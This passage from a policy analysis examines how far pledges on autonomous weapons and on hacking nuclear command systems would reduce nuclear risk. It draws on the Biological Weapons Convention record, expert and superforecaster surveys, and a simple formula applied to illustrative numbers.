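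Concern for its reputation can also lead a government to keep a public promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses American promises on advanced AI, explains that a government that breaks a public commitment can lose support at home and trust abroad. But the commitment is credible only if that loss outweighs the gain from cheating, and a government that expects to win a war by cheating may not care much about its reputation. The loss also depends on the violation becoming public, which makes cyber pledges particularly weak if victims keep violations secret.

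### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators tried to add a verification system to the convention, but the United States rejected their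 draft in 2001.

The sceptics were clearly right about compliance. Reciprocity did not restrain the Soviet Union, and some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Exposure eventually worked, but only after the treaty had been in force for 14 years, and because one man defected.

The treaty may not have harmed the countries that obeyed it. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but an American stockpile of anthrax would not have protected anyone from it. The United States complied out of self-interest and would have had little reason to resume production even if it had known about the cheating.

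Wan and colleagues compare autonomous weapons with biological ones because both can draw on civilian technology and major powers have resisted binding rules on both. But self-interest is a weaker restraint on drones, because a navy that waits for human approval could lose its fleet to one that has secretly stopped requiring it. States would do better to start with an incidents agreement that sets minimum distances, because a rival can check whether those are kept.

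A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems is closer to the biological case. If Russia broke it while the United States kept it, Russian hackers would get no deeper into American networks than they would have without a pledge, because American access to Russian systems does not keep Russians out of American ones. The United States would lose the intelligence and wartime options that its own hacking might have provided, but its defences would be weaker only if officials trusted the pledge enough to stop looking for intruders.

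## Estimates of how much these measures would reduce nuclear risk

Nobody can measure how much rules on autonomous weapons or hacking would lower the risk of nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one and hardly any such rules exist. The available estimates are informed guesses, which suggest that the rules would help a little and that some other measures would help more.

### A survey of experts and skilled forecasters

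The largest set of guesses comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. It surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

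It is unclear whether the superforecasters or the experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting one to six months ahead. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to work on preventing it. A 2005 survey doesn't settle the question. In it, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but even if the estimate was right, there was an 80 per cent chance of that outcome.

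The panel included few people from Russia, China or the Koreas. Its members answered between March and August 2024, before Operation Spiderweb, the end of New START and the rise in AI-assisted hacking.

### What the panel thought of specific policies

Williams and colleagues told participants to judge six general policies only by their effects, not by what their adoption would reveal about relations between governments.

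| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken launch | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Shared assessment of AI risks and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command, among China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
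| Ending the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Treaty against producing more material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

None of these is a rule on autonomous weapons or cyber operations. The AI moratorium comes closest, but it concerns software in nuclear command, not drones.

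Survey respondents also estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. One was an agreement between at least two nuclear-armed states not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, even to spy. The median expert gave such an agreement a 20 per cent chance and would lower the forecast risk by 10 per cent if it happened. The median superforecaster gave it a 22 per cent chance and would not change the forecast.

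The 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret. In this part of the survey, participants could count what an event would reveal as well as what it would cause, and two rivals able to sign such an agreement would probably have better relations in general. The figure is therefore too high as an estimate of the agreement's own effect. But it might be too low for a pact between the United States and Russia or China, because the definition also covered pacts that would change almost nothing, such as one between Britain and France.

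The survey also asked about a statement by all eight openly nuclear-armed states that humans would stay in control of launch. The median participant in each group expected the statement to have no effect on the risk, although the median expert thought the AI moratorium would cut it by a fifth. This fits the argument that promises about the final launch decision do not cover the software that produces warnings and advice.

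Fifteen experts and four superforecasters considered an American promise not to attack North Korea's nuclear command system before a launch. The median expert expected the promise to reduce risk by 10 per cent, and the median superforecaster expected no reduction. Experts put the chance of such a promise at 5 per cent and superforecasters put it at 2 per cent.

### Later forecasts and rankings of goals

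Later work forecasts nuclear risk but does not estimate how much these measures would reduce it. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports a pilot study comparing the probabilities that skilled forecasters and subject experts gave to nuclear use and to escalation after it. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes a group that produced forecasts on India and Pakistan, and on Israel and Iran, fast enough to inform responses within 12 hours. Forecasts like these could help a government in a crisis.

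Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sent 229 people a survey on policy goals for AI governance. *Research project idea intermediate goals for nuclear risk* suggests a similar survey on nuclear risk. The organisation also began its own review of nuclear goals, and its *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons* tentatively rates lowering the odds of nuclear conflict as the least promising of four categories of goal. This rating is a quick judgement in a blog post, and it concerns where extra effort would do most to protect humanity's long-term survival, a narrower aim than preventing nuclear war.

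The best available ranking comes from Williams and colleagues' experts, who each ranked nine policies by preference. The crisis network had an average rank of 3.3 and fail-safe reviews 3.8. The promise to North Korea averaged 6.8 among the experts who considered it.

### How the risk divides among paths

A rule can only reduce the risk from the path to nuclear war that it covers, so its value depends on how much of the total risk comes from that path. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Its model covers 14 scenarios, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published it. If each scenario is unlikely, the total risk is close to the sum of the separate risks. But the paper does not estimate those separate risks, so it does not show how much each path contributes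 to the total.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, earlier modelled in detail one path to nuclear war, in which American or Russian officials mistake a false alarm for an attack. They used fault trees, which trace the failures that would have to combine, and assumed that false alarms occur at random, at a constant average rate. Their range for the probability of such a war reached 7 per cent a year, far above what Williams and colleagues' panel expected from all causes, though the panel considered only wars that kill more than 10 million people.

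The panel's forecasts roughly divide the risk by cause. The median expert saw a 1.3 per cent chance that some state would fire a nuclear weapon before 2030 in the mistaken belief that it was under attack, and a 1 per cent chance each of deliberate use and accidental detonation. The median superforecaster gave 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05 per cent respectively. Adding medians is crude, but deliberate use makes up about 30 per cent of the experts' total and 77 per cent of the superforecasters'. Measures against misunderstanding therefore look much more valuable if the experts are right.

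The survey also implies a rough ceiling on what a rule about drones might achieve. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in one year before 2030, and estimated that such a war would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 3.1. So about 15.5 per cent of the total risk (5 per cent × 3.1) comes from futures with such a war. The other 84.5 per cent comes from the 95 per cent of futures without one, so the risk in those futures is 89 per cent of the original (84.5 ÷ 95). Ruling out the war would therefore cut the risk by about 11 per cent. The same calculation for fighting between China and the United States gives 9 per cent.

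An incidents agreement for autonomous craft could prevent only wars that start by accident. If one in ten wars started this way, and the agreement prevented all of them, it would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent for each pair of countries. Even that may be too high, since a war would also be a sign of bad relations, which the agreement would not improve.

### A simple formula

The same reasoning works for any rule:

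**Reduction in yearly risk = yearly risk through one path × share of that path the rule forbids × chance that the rule holds in a crisis**

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much a pledge not to hack nuclear command systems would reduce the risk of nuclear war. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent and a tenth of it comes from intrusions into nuclear networks, the risk from intrusions is 0.1 per cent. If the pledge covers 60 per cent of the dangerous intrusions and has a 30 per cent chance of holding, the reduction is 0.1 per cent × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.018 percentage points, which is 1.8 per cent of the total risk.

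Over 20 years, the pledge would lower the chance of nuclear war from 18.2 to 17.9 per cent. If such a war killed 10 million people, this reduction would save an average of 1,800 lives a year.

The next table changes one input at a time. The low and high values are also invented.

| Input | Starting value | Reduction with a low value | Reduction with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yearly risk | 1% | 0.0009 points (at 0.05%) | 0.036 points (at 2%) |
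| Part of the risk that runs through the path | 10% | 0.0036 points (at 2%) | 0.054 points (at 30%) |
| Share of the path the rule forbids | 60% | 0.009 points (at 30%) | 0.027 points (at 90%) |
| Chance that the rule holds | 30% | 0.003 points (at 5%) | 0.048 points (at 80%) |

The total risk makes the biggest difference to the number of lives at stake, but it scales the benefit of every rule equally, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. That choice depends most on the size of the path and the chance that the rule will hold, each of which changes the result about fifteenfold, while coverage changes it threefold. Negotiators can't do much about the size of the path, so they would do better to accept a narrower pledge that governments will keep than a broad one they will break.

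The chance that the pledge would hold is also easy to overestimate. The estimate should count only cases in which a government would have broken in without the pledge, because in other cases the pledge prevents nothing. The intrusions that could lead to nuclear war would mostly happen in the worst crises, when the temptation to break in is greatest. Kwong and colleagues quote an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster. A president with similar advisers might soon break the pledge.

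Under the formula, the survey's median estimate of a 10 per cent reduction would require 56 per cent of all nuclear risk to involve intrusions, assuming the same coverage and the same chance that the agreement holds. The median expert must have been more optimistic about compliance or included the effect of the better relations that an agreement would reveal.

### Whether a rule could increase the risk

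In the worked example, the pledge leaves a yearly risk of 0.982 per cent. If a side effect of the pledge made the remaining dangers just 2 per cent worse, the pledge would do more harm than good.

These measures could make a state rely more on nuclear weapons by denying it conventional or cyber options. NATO did this during the Cold War, when it threatened to use nuclear weapons first because it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe. Some Russians now defend their country's smaller nuclear weapons as an answer to NATO's conventional strength. A ban on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect on a country that depended on drones to stop an invasion. The argument is weaker for a norm against hacking nuclear command systems. In the 580-player war game, only teams with a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, which suggests that the cyber option encouraged nuclear attacks instead of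 replacing them.

False confidence is a bigger worry for a cyber pledge. If one side cheated and trusted the other not to, it would have a cyber weapon and believe itself safe from one, like the teams that used nuclear weapons most often in the game. Its rival might also have stopped looking for intruders. A government that signs such a pledge should therefore keep defending its networks as if it had not signed.

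Some of Williams and colleagues' participants expected limits to backfire. One of the 15 experts and one of the four superforecasters thought the promise to North Korea would raise the risk. Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought the same about ending the president's sole launch authority. Those participants feared that the response would be slower, that enemies would be bolder and that allies might build their own nuclear weapons. Four of the eight superforecasters who considered a cut in America's smaller nuclear weapons thought it would make catastrophe more likely. These are small numbers of people, and most participants expected most of the restraints to help or make no difference.

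### Steps a state can take alone

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear systems for faults, false alarms and human errors that could lead to a launch, then works out how to fix them. The United States announced one in its 2022 nuclear policy review. No participant thought that reviews by all nuclear-armed states would increase the risk, though 22 per cent of experts expected no effect. Sceptics said that governments already do this privately, that the quality would vary, and that accidents are a minor part of the danger. The odds of adoption in the table are low largely because every nuclear-armed state, including North Korea and Israel, would have to take part, although one government can start without the others.

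The formula shows why a country's review of its own systems may compare well with a pledge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of nuclear risk comes from false alarms and misread warnings, and that half of this involves one country's systems. If its review finds fixes for a fifth of these problems and the fixes work 80 per cent of the time, total risk falls by 2.4 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for the pledge. A repaired sensor also keeps working in a crisis, whatever the rival does. The review takes staff time and engineering work, but the country gives up no weapons or intelligence.

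Other steps could reduce nuclear risk more but would be harder to take. Sixteen experts considered an end to America's launch-on-warning policy. Their median estimate was that it would cut the risk by 20 per cent, although two of them thought it would raise the risk. Superforecasters expected a cut of only 3 per cent. Both groups thought the policy was unlikely to end, with experts putting the chance at 5 per cent and superforecasters at 2 per cent.

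Separating nuclear from conventional forces may also reduce the risk more than a cyber pledge would. The median expert thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the two would become more intertwined by 2030, and that this would raise the risk by 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for a war with Russia, preventing it would cut the risk by 15 per cent. However, the median superforecaster expected no effect, and one rounded number is weak grounds for an expensive rebuilding of command networks.

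A state acting alone cannot stop its rivals from threatening its forces. A fail-safe review in Beijing might catch a false alarm, but it would give China no reason to think that American hackers had stayed out of its launch network. China could make that network harder to disable, at its own expense, or seek a promise from Washington to stay out of it. The promise would cost less, but China would still need the stronger network in case the United States broke it.
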